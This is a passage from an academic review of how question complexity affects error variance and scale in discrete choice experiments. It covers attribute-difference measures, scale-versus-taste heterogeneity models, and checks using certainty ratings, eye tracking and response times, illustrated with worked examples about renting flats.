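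In Experiment 1, doubling the number of attributes was associated with more than three times as many users of take-the-best. With eight attributes and a different pair of symbols for each, 12 of 20 people used it. People who kept to a compensatory rule made more errors in applying it. Harder questions therefore seem to have led some people to use a different rule and made other people's choices noisier.

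Experiment 2 had twice as many participants and found a much smaller shift. Pachur lists possible reasons, including rest breaks, more training with the symbols, a different laboratory and different pairs of diamonds. The pairs probably mattered a lot. With eight attributes, take-the-best and the compensatory rules disagreed on all 120 pairs in Experiment 1, but in Experiment 2 take-the-best and the weighted sum disagreed on only 18. With four attributes in Experiment 1 they disagreed on only 10. Choices could hardly distinguish the two rules in those conditions, so the classification relied heavily on response times. In Experiment 1, the number of attributes was also confounded with conflict between the rules, which mostly agreed on the four-attribute pairs and always disagreed on the eight-attribute pairs. The increase in errors appeared in both experiments and is the more reliable finding.

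The proportion of participants using each rule also changed little over the 120 questions. This does not support the idea that people begin with a careful rule and simplify as they tire, although Pachur's participants judged diamonds using weights they were given, which is easier than working out their own tastes.

His review of earlier experiments in which people could see all the information found that the share using a non-compensatory rule ranged from 0% to 81%, so it is risky to assume one rule for all hard questions. In marketing, *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* adjusts for complexity in several parts of a single model. It reports that complexity and decision time affected the error in choice models, people's decision strategies and their systematic utilities.

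## Attribute differences and their dispersion as measures (2002–2012)

Two questions with the same choice probabilities have the same entropy, however many trade-offs each requires. Between 2002 and 2012, several researchers instead measured complexity from the attributes, by counting how many differ between the options and calculating how widely and unevenly their levels vary.

Suppose a survey describes flats by four attributes whose levels have known utilities. In the one-difference pair, the second flat is better by 1 on one attribute and otherwise identical to the first. In the trade-off pair, the second flat is better by 3 and 2 on two attributes and worse by 2 on each of the other two. The second flat's total utility is 1 higher in both pairs, so at a scale of 1 it gets 73% of the choices and entropy is 0.58 in both. However, a renter can decide quickly in the one-difference pair but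 has to weigh four differences in the trade-off pair.

The absolute differences add up to 1 in the one-difference pair and 9 in the trade-off pair. The lead is all of that total in the first pair and a ninth of it in the second. In 2024, economists based a measure of comparison difficulty on this ratio of lead to total.

### Five measures from the printed question

DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, used five measures that can be calculated without estimating preferences. Danthurebandara and colleagues list them as the number of options, the number of attributes, the variance of the levels across options, the mean standard deviation of the levels within each option, and the dispersion of those standard deviations. Contu, in *Essays on Choice Modeling*, describes the third measure as the number of attributes that differ.

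The last two need formulas. Let x(j,k) be the level of attribute k in option j, and x̄(j) the average of the K levels in that option. Written out from the verbal description, the spread within option j is

SD(j) = √{[(x(j,1) − x̄(j))² + … + (x(j,K) − x̄(j))²] / K}

and for J options the two measures are

mean spread = [SD(1) + … + SD(J)] / J

dispersion of spread = √{[(SD(1) − mean spread)² + … + (SD(J) − mean spread)²] / J}

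Levels measured in euros and minutes need a common code before they can be averaged, such as 1 for the better level and 0 for the worse. Flat A (€900, 50 m², 40 minutes) scores 1, 0 and 0 against flat B at €1,100, which scores 0, 1 and 1. The standard deviation of each flat's scores is 0.47. If flat B costs €700, it scores 1 on all three attributes and flat A scores 0, so both standard deviations are zero. The mean standard deviation therefore distinguishes the trade-off from the obvious choice, which the straight-line distance between the flats could not do.

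The measures C1 to C5 enter the scale through an exponential:

μ = exp(γ1·C1 + γ2·C2 + … + γ5·C5)

A measure can also enter as a square if its effect changes direction. The researcher estimates the γ coefficients together with the attribute weights. If a coefficient is −0.1, a one-unit increase in that measure lowers the scale by about 10% and raises the error variance by 22%. Like entropy with a flat prior, these measures don't depend on the estimated weights.

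### What raised the error variance

DeShazo and Fermo found that the error variance grew with four of the five measures, including the number of attributes, which they varied from 7 to 9. According to Contu, it also grew considerably with the number of attributes that differed and with both measures of spread.

The number of options had a different effect, with error variance lowest at three options and rising beyond that. One study offered 2 to 7 options and another 6 to 9, so the minimum can only have come from the first, where three is near the bottom of the range. If the curve is a quadratic with its turning point at three, questions with two and four options must also have the same error variance. The evidence is therefore better for the rise after three than for any advantage of three over two.

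In *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, Weng, Morrison and colleagues compared questions that offered the status quo and one, two or three other options. They found signs that extra options made the choice harder but also helped people find a suitable one. The welfare estimates did not differ statistically between the three versions.

Later studies agreed with DeShazo and Fermo on some measures but not others. Contu reports that Caussade and co-authors let the scale depend on five features of the survey at once in 2005 and found that the number of attributes had the largest effect, followed by the number of options and the range of the levels, while the number of questions had the smallest. Mazzotta and Opaluch had already found that variance rose once four or more attributes differed, and Severin's thesis identified the number of differing levels as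 the main source of error variance. In 2003, however, Maddala and co-authors compared a survey in which almost every attribute differed with one in which about two attributes per question were the same. Respondents answered both equally consistently and found them equally difficult.

The mean spread performed worst. In a 2009 study, Sándor and Franses tested it alongside the number of trade-offs and the way the survey presented prices, and they found an effect only for the other two.

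Adding an attribute can also change the estimated weights of the other attributes, not only the scale. If a question leaves out the commute, a renter may suspect that the cheaper flat is far from work, and the estimated rent weight then includes some of the dislike of commuting. Islam, Louviere and Burke found in *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments* (2007) that the presence of an attribute affects both the systematic utilities and the variability of choices. Contu also cites a comparison of respondents in Chile, Australia and Taiwan in which surveys with more attributes generally produced lower values of travel time. A change of scale between surveys cannot alone explain this, because the scale cancels out of money values.

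### Why the spread within an option can mislead

Conlon and colleagues measured the components of Shugan's index in units of utility. Let v(j,k) be the utility that attribute k contributes to option j, and m(j) the average contribution in that option. For two options,

VAR = average of (v(1,k) − m(1))² + average of (v(2,k) − m(2))²

COV = average of (v(1,k) − m(1))(v(2,k) − m(2))

DIF = |V(1) − V(2)|

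where the averages run over the attributes. The variance of the differences between the options, which determines the effort in Shugan's account, is VAR − 2COV.

The next table applies all these measures to the one-difference pair, the trade-off pair, and a new pair of uneven flats. Both uneven flats are poor on the same two attributes and good on the other two, and like the one-difference pair, they differ by 1 on a single attribute.

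| | One-difference pair | Uneven flats, one difference | Trade-off pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flat | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| Second flat | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 0, 0 |
| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Attributes that differ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean spread | 0.22 | 1.64 | 1.15 |
| Dispersion of spread | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| VAR | 0.19 | 5.44 | 2.69 |
| COV | 0 | 2.63 | −1.25 |
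| VAR − 2COV | 0.19 | 0.19 | 5.19 |

Mean spread and VAR are highest for the uneven flats, although a renter can ignore the three attributes on which they match. The dispersion of spread is highest for the one-difference pair, which is the easiest of the three. Only the count and VAR − 2COV single out the trade-off pair. Mean spread may have had no effect for Sándor and Franses because a measure taken within each option does not show whether the options are uneven on the same attributes.

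Mean spread, VAR and COV also depend on where the researcher puts the zero point of each attribute. With the weights used so far, rent, size and commute contribute −4.5, 5.0 and −2.0 to flat A, and −5.5, 6.0 and −1.0 to flat B at €1,100. VAR is 38.6 and COV is 18.8. If each attribute is instead measured as a difference from flat A, the choice is the same, but VAR drops to 0.89 and COV to zero. VAR − 2COV is 0.89 in both cases.

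In Shugan's account, VAR and COV should matter only through VAR − 2COV, so the coefficient on COV should be twice the one on VAR, with the opposite sign. Conlon and colleagues estimated −0.088 for VAR and 0.327 for COV when they measured accuracy by how much of the available utility people obtained, and −0.102 and 0.289 when they measured it by how often people chose the best product. The COV coefficients are 3.7 and 2.8 times the size of the VAR coefficients. This could mean that similar strengths and weaknesses help people more than the theory allows, or only that the zero points were arbitrary.

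### Yogurt for lunch

These estimates use data from 909 members of a Dutch consumer panel who ate yogurt. Each answered eight questions that were the same for everyone and eight more from one of six versions of the survey. The yogurts differed in price, fruit, biological cultures, artificial flavouring, creaminess, fat and packaging, and respondents could always choose to buy nothing.

Conlon and colleagues estimated a mixed logit, in which the weights vary between people according to a normal distribution. They gave each of the 56 questions its own scale and set the first to 1. Letting the scale vary between questions significantly improved the fit, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 388.7 for 55 extra parameters, against a 5% critical value of 73. They then calculated the accuracy of the average consumer for each question and regressed it on VAR, COV, DIF and a measure of length called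 TASK.

TASK counts the mental steps needed to find the best product with certainty. With J products and K attributes, the printed scores all equal 3KJ − 1. That is the number of steps if people read and weight every attribute (2KJ), add up the values for each product (J(K − 1)) and compare the totals (J − 1). The table gives the average of the eight estimated scales for each set of questions.

| Questions | Products | Attributes | TASK | Average scale |
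|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to everyone | 2 | 7 | 41 | 1.08 |
| Control version | 2 | 7 | 41 | 1.08 |
| Fewer attributes | 2 | 3 | 17 | 1.53 |
| Dominated product added | 3 | 7 | 62 | 1.58 |
| Two products added | 4 | 7 | 83 | 1.58 |
| Four products added | 6 | 7 | 125 | 1.45 |
| Wider range of levels | 2 | 7 | 41 | 0.85 |

The control group matched the common questions, so the differences between the versions are unlikely to come from fatigue or practice. Removing four attributes halved the error variance, which agrees with DeShazo and Fermo. Adding products also raised the scale. TASK rises with both attributes and products, so a single coefficient on it averages two opposite effects, which helps explain why that coefficient was insignificant. Conlon and colleagues' idea that people try harder with long questions fits the scales for extra products but not those for extra attributes.

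The wide-range version had the lowest scale, which is the best support in the data for the idea that large conflicting differences make choices erratic. However, this version also raised the highest fat content from 3.5% to 7.5%, and the model used one weight per percentage point. If people mind each extra point less at higher fat levels, the model overstates the difference in utility, and a lower scale compensates for this.

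The evidence for DIF is even weaker. In the wide-range version, the scale averages 1.17 over the three questions with the smallest utility difference and 0.66 over the other five, so answers to the supposedly easier questions had a larger error variance. DIF still has a positive effect in the regression because the accuracy measure rises with the utility difference even when the scale falls.

The printed values of VAR − 2COV + DIF add up to 0.73 for every common question and to 2.44 for every wide-range question. This would happen if DIF were the square of the average attribute difference instead of the absolute difference in utility that the paper defines. Because the sum is fixed, a larger DIF always comes with a smaller variance of differences, so comparisons within these versions cannot separate the two.

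Conlon and colleagues also repeated the regressions for 500 simulated consumers with different tastes. VAR had the expected negative sign for more than 90% of them and was significant for about 58%. This shows that the result does not depend on using the average consumer. It adds no new evidence about the scales, because all 500 regressions use the same 56 estimated scales.

Two of the same researchers went further in *Complexity effects in choice experiment-based models* (Dellaert, Donkers and van Soest, 2012), which measured complexity by the number of options, the number of attributes and how similar the most attractive options were in utility. Complexity affected people's decision strategies and systematic utilities as well as the error, so the researchers built a complexity-adjusted mixed logit and used it to predict market shares under different levels of complexity. Such predictions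 matter to a company that surveys people with short questions but sells its product on a crowded shelf. They would be wrong if complexity changed the weights and the model let it change only the scale.

### Surveys designed for a varying scale

A question in which many attributes differ lets the researcher learn about several weights at once, but people may answer it less consistently. Contu describes a 2008 comparison of 44 survey designs by Louviere and co-authors, in which designs with more attributes and more differing levels were statistically more efficient but respondents answered them less consistently. Information about the weights is proportional to the square of the scale. If extra differences lower the scale by 30%, each answer provides about half the information the researcher planned for, and the survey needs about twice as many respondents.

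Danthurebandara and colleagues accounted for this effect when choosing survey questions, using entropy as the complexity measure. They assumed distributions for the attribute weights and for θ1 and θ2, the parameters that link the scale to entropy. They scored each candidate survey by its D-error, which summarizes how uncertain all the estimates will be. The D-error is the determinant of the inverse information matrix, raised to the power of one over the number of parameters. They averaged it over 2,000 draws from the assumed distributions. Their search started from a random survey, changed one attribute level at a time and kept each change that lowered the average. They repeated the search from 1,500 random starts.

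They compared these surveys with ones optimised for a constant scale, using 100 simulated respondents each time. The combined error in all the parameters fell by 20% to 26% for 15 questions with two options, and by 30% to 36% for six questions with three options.

The larger gain for three options probably comes from the assumed curve. With θ1 = −2 and θ2 = 3, one of their two settings, the scale at an exact tie is 1.06 for two options and 4.2 for three. Under the formula, a three-way tie therefore provides about 17 times the information it would at a scale of 1, so an algorithm that uses the formula will favour near-ties. But choice data provide the least information about the scale at near-ties, so the gain depends on the part of the curve with the weakest support. Contu also cites a 2005 experiment by Viney and co-authors in which the design with balanced utilities had the most unexplained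 variance of the three compared, although the differences in scale were not significant.

Danthurebandara and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong curve. When the true relation between entropy and the logarithm of the scale was straight or nearly so, designing for a quadratic reduced accuracy by about 16%. Designing for a straight line when the relation was clearly curved reduced it more, so they recommend always assuming a quadratic. Both versions assume that entropy determines the scale. If the number of conflicting attributes matters instead, nothing in their method discourages close options that differ on every attribute, and if the scale were half as high as assumed, each answer would provide a quarter of the expected information.

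### The measures side by side

| Measure | Inputs | Unit | Estimated preferences needed? | Number of options | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that differ | Printed levels | Attributes | No | Needs a rule for three or more | Larger or smaller differences |
| Mean spread and its dispersion | Coded levels | Set by the coding | No | Averaged out, so a separate term | Swapping levels between attributes within one option |
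| TASK | Numbers of products and attributes | Mental steps | No | Rises with each product | Any change of levels |
| VAR, COV and DIF | Levels and weights | Utility, squared for VAR and COV | Yes | Defined for pairs | For DIF, more conflict with the same totals |
| Entropy, flat prior | Coded levels | None, but the coding matters | No | Rises with equally good options | More conflict with the same totals |
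| Entropy, estimated weights | Levels, weights and scale | None | Yes | Rises with equally good options | More conflict with the same totals |

Swait and Adamowicz chose entropy to summarise the other measures, but it can stay the same while the number of conflicting attributes changes, as in the one-difference and trade-off pairs. Counts can also stay the same while entropy changes. Flats A and B differ in all three attributes whether B costs €700 or €1,100, but entropy is 0.19 in the first case and 0.58 in the second.

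A model could include both the lead in utility and the variance of the differences, VAR − 2COV, which does not depend on the zero points. The survey would need questions in which the two vary separately, unlike the two-product questions about yogurt. The model would still leave out the effect of presentation. Sándor and Franses found that stating the same price in different ways changed how consistently people chose, but none of the measures in the table changes when only the wording of a price does.

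## Whether scale effects are differences in taste (1999–2024)

These measures describe the question, but most models that use them give every respondent the same weights. Swait and Adamowicz did so in 1999 and admitted that differences in taste might explain part of their scale effect. They also warned of the opposite error, in which researchers let tastes vary between people and mistake the effect of complexity on scale for differences in taste. Switching to a probit or nested logit model does not remove the problem, because scale and weights multiply each other in those models too.

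### Furnished and unfurnished flats

Suppose some flats come with furniture. Half of the renters want it and give it a weight of 2, while the other half already own furniture and give it a weight of −2. All renters give the same weights to rent, size and commute, and have a scale of 1 in every question. If two flats differ only in furniture, 88% of the renters who want it choose the furnished flat, and so do 12% of the others. The pooled share is 50%, the same as if everyone had chosen at random.

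The left column of the table gives the furnished flat's lead on rent, size and commute combined. The right column gives the scale an analyst would infer from the pooled share. The analyst's model has one weight for furniture, which is estimated at zero if the furnished flat is better on the other attributes as often as it is worse.

| Lead on the other attributes | Share among renters who want furniture | Share among the others | Pooled share | Inferred scale |
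|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | – |
| 0.5 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 0.61 |

When neither flat has furniture, a lead of 1 gives a share of 73%, which implies a scale of 1. When only one has furniture, the inferred scale falls to 0.45 and the error variance looks about five times as large. An analyst who let the scale depend on the number of differing attributes would estimate a coefficient of about −0.8 and conclude that the extra attribute had made the question harder. The inferred scale also rises with the lead, so it falls as entropy rises. Both patterns appear even though every renter in the example finds all the questions equally hard.

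Tastes usually vary by degree, and the effect then follows a simple formula. Let s(k) be the standard deviation of the weight on attribute k across people, and Δ(k) the difference between two options on that attribute. If the weights vary independently of each other and μ = 1, a model with one set of weights leaves unexplained a variance of

π²/3 + s(1)²Δ(1)² + … + s(K)²Δ(K)²

The term π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance of the difference between two logit errors. The other terms come from taste. If the commute weight averages −0.05 per minute with a standard deviation of 0.05, a difference of 20 minutes between two flats adds 1 to the variance, 40 minutes adds 4 and 60 minutes adds 9. The inferred scale is about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.52 respectively.

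The sum grows with every attribute that differs and with the size of each difference. DeShazo and Fermo found that error variance grew with the number of differing attributes, and Dellaert, Brazell and Louviere found that it grew with price differences. Differences in taste would produce both results even if nobody found the questions difficult. If options close in utility also have similar attributes, differences in taste can also make the scale rise with entropy, as it did over part of the range in most of the 1999 data sets.

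### Scale mistaken for taste

Swait and Bernardino (2000), in *Distinguishing taste variation from error structure in discrete choice data*, looked at the opposite error. According to Swait and Adamowicz, they compared three market segments that had answered similar choice questions. The segments seemed to have completely different tastes until Swait and Bernardino allowed for differences in scale, after which the segments turned out to share some tastes. Swait and Bernardino suggested that similar tastes may be more common than researchers think.

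The same error can occur within a sample. Suppose all renters have the weights used so far, but half have a scale of 0.5 and half a scale of 2. The rent and commute weights, multiplied by the scale, are −0.0025 and −0.025 for the first half, and −0.01 and −0.1 for the second. Everyone would still pay €10 a month for a minute less of commuting. But a mixed logit that draws the two weights independently will also include renters who would pay €40 (−0.0025 for rent and −0.1 for the commute) and renters who would pay €2.50 (−0.01 and −0.025).

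Experiments that compare two conditions face a similar problem. In *What If Consumer Experiments Impact Variances as Well as Means?* (2001), Louviere argued that many differences in average preference that consumer researchers report may be differences in variability. Suppose 73% of people choose flat B over flat A in a quiet room and 62% in a noisy one. The noise may have lowered B's utility by 0.5, or it may have halved the scale. We can distinguish these explanations by also comparing B with a third flat whose utility is 1 higher than B's in the quiet room. In that comparison, 27% choose B in the quiet room. In the noisy room, B's share would fall to 18% if its utility had dropped, but rise to 38% if the scale had halved.

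*Mean and variability effects in decision framing* reports five studies that compared asking people which option they would choose with asking which they would reject. The wording changed both average preferences and their variability. An eye-tracking study in the series suggested that differences in how people gathered information were unlikely to explain the results.

### A model with both kinds of difference

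Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tried to estimate both kinds of difference at once. Their working paper became a *Marketing Science* article in 2010. The model gives person n this weight on attribute k:

w(n,k) = μ(n)·b(k) + g·s(k)·z(n,k) + (1 − g)·μ(n)·s(k)·z(n,k)

Here b(k) is the average weight, s(k) the spread of tastes, z(n,k) a standard normal draw, and μ(n) the person's scale, which follows a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1. The parameter g lies between 0 and 1. If g is 0, the scale multiplies the whole weight, and if g is 1, it multiplies only the average. For someone with a scale of 2 whose commute weight before scaling is 0.02 above an average of −0.05, the scaled weight is −0.06 if g is 0 and −0.08 if g is 1.

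If μ(n) is 1 for everyone, the model becomes the ordinary mixed logit with normal weights. If all the s(k) are zero, people differ only in scale. Fiebig and colleagues fitted all three models to ten stated-choice data sets on medical procedures, mobile phones, food delivery, holidays and charge cards. Two information criteria, BIC and CAIC, favoured a model with varying scale in all ten: the generalized model in seven and the scale-only model in three. The AIC, which penalises extra parameters less, slightly favoured the mixed logit in the two charge card data sets.

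The generalized model did better because it could represent people who choose almost entirely by one attribute and people who choose almost at random. The normal mixed logit fits both groups badly.

Fiebig and colleagues also found that varying scale alone accounted for a far larger share of the total improvement over the ordinary logit in the four data sets on medical decisions or mobile phones than in the six on pizza delivery, holidays or charge cards. They suggested that scale differences matter more when the products are complex, partly because some attributes are themselves hard to evaluate. Measures based on counting attributes would not detect that kind of difficulty. Fiebig and colleagues called the hypothesis preliminary, and it depends on the model's ability to distinguish scale from taste.

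### Why a better fit does not settle it

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that these models cannot separate the two. Scale and weights appear in the logit formula only as a product, so if they vary randomly between people, the probability of the observed answers depends only on the distribution of that product. Two models that imply the same distribution therefore fit equally well, even if one attributes the variation to scale and the other to taste. If the distributions differ, the better-fitting model may simply have a distribution with a more suitable shape.

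The generalized model multiplies a lognormal variable by a normal one, and the product's distribution can be skewed and long-tailed, unlike a normal distribution. Hess and Rose add that when g is above zero, μ(n) is no longer a scale in the usual sense, because it doesn't multiply the whole weight.

They illustrate this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives the log likelihood of each model with and without a separate lognormal scale, which adds one parameter.

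| Time and cost weights across people | Without a separate scale | With a separate scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −11,378.70 | −10,257.30 | 1,121.4 |
| Normal, independent | −9,663.57 | −9,367.48 | 296.1 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,653.97 | −9,347.30 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,462.84 | −9,326.45 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.70 | −9,323.86 | 2.8 |

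When the weights are normally distributed, adding a separate scale greatly improves the fit, which earlier researchers would have taken as evidence that people differ in scale. When the weights are correlated and lognormal, the gain almost disappears. A lognormal weight multiplied by a lognormal scale is still lognormal, so the separate scale adds no flexibility, and Hess and Rose attribute the remaining difference to simulation error.

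The estimates for the lognormal models show how arbitrary the split is. In the model with independent weights and a separate scale, the scale accounts for 95% of the variance in the logarithm of the time weight. If the weights are correlated instead, it accounts for less than 1%. The total variance is 3.6 in both models, and the fit is practically the same.

The choice of assumption also affects estimates of monetary value. When Hess and Rose replaced an ordinary logit with a model in which people differ only in scale, the estimated value of an hour of travel time fell from about 38 to 9 Danish kroner.

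The argument is convincing because it follows from the formula and does not depend on the Danish data. It leaves open whether people differ in scale, a possibility Hess and Rose do not dispute. Researchers can still choose between these models by how well they fit. Keane and Wasi (2016), in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*, compare the mixed logit and the generalized model on three data sets because the way people differ determines how demand responds to prices.

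### What a test for unequal variance detects

Hess and Rose exempt models that tie the scale to something the researcher observes, citing the 2001 article by Swait and Adamowicz as an example. They recommend this approach but warn that the estimated scale may still reflect differences in weights that the model leaves out. The furniture example is such a case, because the researcher observes which questions involve furniture.

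Statistical tests for a varying scale do not remove the ambiguity. *Small-sample properties of tests for heteroscedasticity in the conditional logit model* (Hole, 2006) compared several tests that are equivalent in very large samples. No test was best throughout. The likelihood-ratio test, which Swait and Adamowicz used, and one version of the Wald test had good properties in moderate samples and were relatively powerful. The Wald test requires estimating only the model with a varying scale, and compares the estimates with their standard errors.

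In the furniture example, every renter has a constant scale, but a powerful test would still reject a constant scale. If one option leads by 1 on the other attributes, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of rejecting it with about 240 answers to pairs that differ in furniture and 240 to pairs that don't.

Fiorentini, Sentana and Amengual (2024), in *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, studied a general test that checks whether a logit model is correct by comparing two estimates of the precision of its weights, which should agree if it is. They showed that it resembles a test for unequal error variances. This supports Andrew Chesher's 1984 interpretation of the test as a check for unobserved differences between people.

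### Easy and hard questions for the same person

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing how the same person answers easy and hard questions. Suppose a renter has the same weights w throughout and her scale depends only on the complexity C(t) of question t. The probability of all her answers is

P = average over w of the product over t of exp[μ(C(t))·V(i(t))] / Σ exp[μ(C(t))·V(j)]

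where i(t) is the option she chose in question t, Σ adds up over the options in that question, V depends on w, and the average runs over the distribution of weights in the population. Her overall scale remains unknown, but the ratio of her scale in hard questions to her scale in easy ones affects P, because the same weights apply to both. If she takes the better of two flats 88% of the time in a clear layout and 73% in a confusing one, her log odds have fallen from 2 to 1 and her scale has halved, whatever her weights are. Hess and Rose's proof does not rule this out, because it concerns a scale that stays the same across all of a person's answers.

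One person rarely answers enough questions to measure this. Even if the weights are known, sixteen answers to pairs with a lead of 1 estimate the logarithm of the scale with a standard error of about 0.56, while halving the scale changes that logarithm by 0.69. Researchers therefore have to combine many people, assume that complexity affects them all equally, and choose a distribution for the weights. If they choose the wrong distribution, they again confuse differences in taste with changes in scale. For example, a normal distribution for the furniture weight would imply that many renters are nearly indifferent to furniture, although nobody in the example is, and a varying scale could compensate for part of the resulting misfit.

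The yogurt study by Conlon and colleagues meets some of these conditions, because each person answered sixteen questions and the weights could vary between people. The scale still differed between questions, so normally distributed differences in taste don't explain all of its variation. Differences in taste may explain some of it, since the wide-range questions had the lowest scale and a poorly chosen distribution of tastes matters most where the options differ most.

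Asking the same question twice is a more direct check. When two flats differ only in furniture, the renters in the example give the same answer both times in 79% of cases, compared with 50% if they chose at random. If a confusing layout halved everyone's scale, agreement would fall to 61%. The pooled share would be 50% with either layout, so an analyst who looked only at pooled shares would miss the effect of difficulty on these questions.

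Repeated questions can also show whether people have changed their decision rule. A renter who responds to a confusing layout by taking the cheapest flat may answer the clear and confusing versions differently, but she will repeat her answer when the confusing version comes back. The repeats need enough other questions between them, because people who remember their first answer may give it again.

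## Certainty ratings, response times and eye movements as checks (2005–2026)

Asking the same question twice shows how consistently people answer it, but not whether they found it hard. Entropy and the attribute measures are also only proxies for difficulty, because researchers calculate them without consulting respondents. Some researchers have tried to measure difficulty more directly by asking respondents how sure they were or how hard the question was, recording where they looked, or timing their answers.

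### How sure people are

*Tough and easy choices* (Olsen, Lundhede and colleagues, 2011) used two separate choice experiments about nature in which respondents also reported how certain they were of their choices. Certainty rose significantly with the difference in utility between the chosen option and the best alternative. People with higher incomes were more certain, and there was some evidence that men were more certain than women. Certainty may also have grown with practice in the first experiment, which described the good in broad terms, but not in the second, which described it more specifically.

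This utility difference depends on which flat the renter chooses as well as on how close the two flats are in utility. A renter who chooses flat B at €1,100 over flat A gets a difference of 1, and one who chooses flat A gets −1, although both answered the same question, with an entropy of 0.58. The measure therefore partly reflects whether an answer agrees with the model. If people who pick the lower-ranked flat are less certain, certainty would rise with the difference even in a survey whose questions were all equally close.

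*Task complexity and response certainty in discrete choice experiments* (Regier, Watson and colleagues, 2014) studied choices between drug treatments for juvenile idiopathic arthritis. Respondents were less certain when the options were closer in utility, which agrees with the nature surveys. But Regier and colleagues interpreted uncertainty as a sign that someone had deliberated instead of answering by intuition. When they gave more weight to the less certain respondents, their model became more precise.

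Greater precision doesn't require greater care, though. The attribute differences between flats A and B are equally large whether B costs €1,100 or €700. At a constant scale, an answer's information about the weights is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing B. This is 0.20 at €1,100 and 0.045 at €700, so the closer choice is over four times as informative. Respondents who face many close choices would therefore be less certain but give more informative answers, regardless of how hard they think.

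Chambers, Masatolioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, present a theoretical study of how common measures of difficulty relate to one another. One of their concepts, understanding, is equivalent to the compensation, in units of utility, that a person would need to switch to the other option. Confidence coincides with understanding in perception experiments that pay only for correct answers. Choices between flats have no known correct answer, and some mistakes are worse than others. Chambers and colleagues advise caution in interpreting measures of difficulty and in applying methods from perception experiments to economics.

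### Scores for difficulty

*Subjective Choice Difficulty as a Context Effect in Stated Preference Surveys*, a conference paper by Duquette, Cameron and DeShazo (2009), describes a survey that asked people directly how difficult they found their choices. Duquette (2010) gives a full account in *Choice Difficulty and Risk Perceptions in Environmental Economics*. American adults chose between two programmes of diagnostic testing, which would reduce their risk of particular illnesses for a monthly fee, or rejected both. After each of five such choices, they rated its difficulty from 1 (easy) to 7 (very difficult). The average rating was 2.88 across 8,807 choices by 1,789 people.

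Duquette first estimated attribute weights from the choices and used them to compute entropy, then predicted the scores with an ordered probit, a model for ranked categories. Entropy was a significant predictor, and so was a simpler measure, the standard deviation of the options' utilities. The two are so closely related that neither was significant when both were in the model.

The direction of the entropy effect is not entirely clear. Duquette attributes the effect to options being close in utility, which implies that scores rise with entropy, but also describes the entropy coefficient as negative. The coefficient could be negative because the minus sign was left out of the entropy formula.

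The attribute measures did no better. Scores were highest at a mean spread of 1.06, in the middle of the range from 0.82 to 1.31. The dispersion of spread raised scores when Duquette added it alone, but its effect was no longer significant when the model also included the mean spread.

Women, people with higher incomes and people without any college education gave higher scores, while older respondents gave lower ones. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, a later summary of the project on Cameron's website, concludes that the common measures do not fully explain the scores and lists the work as suspended.

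A low score can mean that the question was easy or that the respondent made little effort to answer it. About 40% of the "easy" scores came from people who gave that score to all five questions. "Easy" was always the leftmost answer, so some of them may have just clicked through. People who rejected both programmes every time also gave lower scores.

### Where people look

In *The eyes have it*, Ryan, Krucien and Hermens (2018) tracked the eyes of 58 current and former students at the University of Aberdeen. In each of the twelve questions analysed, participants chose between two programmes for reducing obesity and their current situation. Each programme had seven attributes, so the screen showed 14 cells of information.

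The outcome is the natural logarithm of the total time a person looked at a cell during one question. If the coefficient on difficulty is b, each extra unit of difficulty multiplies looking time by exp(b). Ryan and colleagues fitted the model to 8,421 observations with each of three measures of difficulty.

| Measure | Source of weights | Coefficient | Standard error | Extra looking time per unit | Log likelihood |
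|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Earlier UK survey | 0.088 | 0.028 | 9% | −8,819.7 |
| Entropy | The 58 participants' choices | 0.282 | 0.045 | 33% | −8,805.1 |
| Dispersion of spread | None needed | 0.336 | 0.091 | 40% | −8,816.8 |

Entropy and dispersion are in different units, so the table does not show that dispersion matters more. One unit of entropy is nearly the whole range for three options. With a coefficient of 0.282, a one-unit rise would increase the time spent looking at a cell from 0.50 to 0.66 seconds. One unit of dispersion may be far more than the questions differed by, and an increase of 0.2 would lengthen looking time by 7%. People looked about 30% longer at attributes in the top two rows than at those in the middle.

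The two entropy coefficients differ by a factor of three because they use different weights. Ryan and colleagues used dispersion for their main results because entropy depends on people's choices, which may depend on how long they looked. Weights from the earlier survey avoid this problem, but they describe the general population. If they fit students badly, they add error to entropy, which tends to pull its coefficient towards zero. The participants' own weights give the best fit, as expected if either problem is present.

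All three coefficients are positive, so people looked longer at questions the researchers classed as harder, whichever measure they used. This agreement only modestly supports the measures, because dispersion can be highest for a very easy question, as it was for the flats that differed in a single attribute.

Uggeldahl, Jacobsen and colleagues (2016), in *Choice certainty in Discrete Choice Experiments*, counted how often people shifted their gaze between options. They found that the number of shifts reflected people's stated certainty and was also linked to the scale parameter. However, the gain from eye tracking was small, and response time was a better proxy for certainty.

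### How long people take

Online surveys can record response times at almost no cost, which allows much larger samples. Atzori, Pellegrini and colleagues (2021), in *Response-times and subjective complexity of food choices*, timed 2,855 people in Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom. Each person answered ten questions, choosing one of two hot dog sausages described by eight attributes, or neither. After dropping the fastest 2.5% and the slowest 2.5% of times, the researchers had 27,121 answers, which took an average of 16 seconds each.

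They computed entropy from each person's own estimated weights instead of one set for the whole sample, and divided it by ln 3 to give a value from 0 to 1. The outcome is again a logarithm. The entropy and question-order effects in the table come from one model, and the other two effects come from another.

| Change | Coefficient | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|
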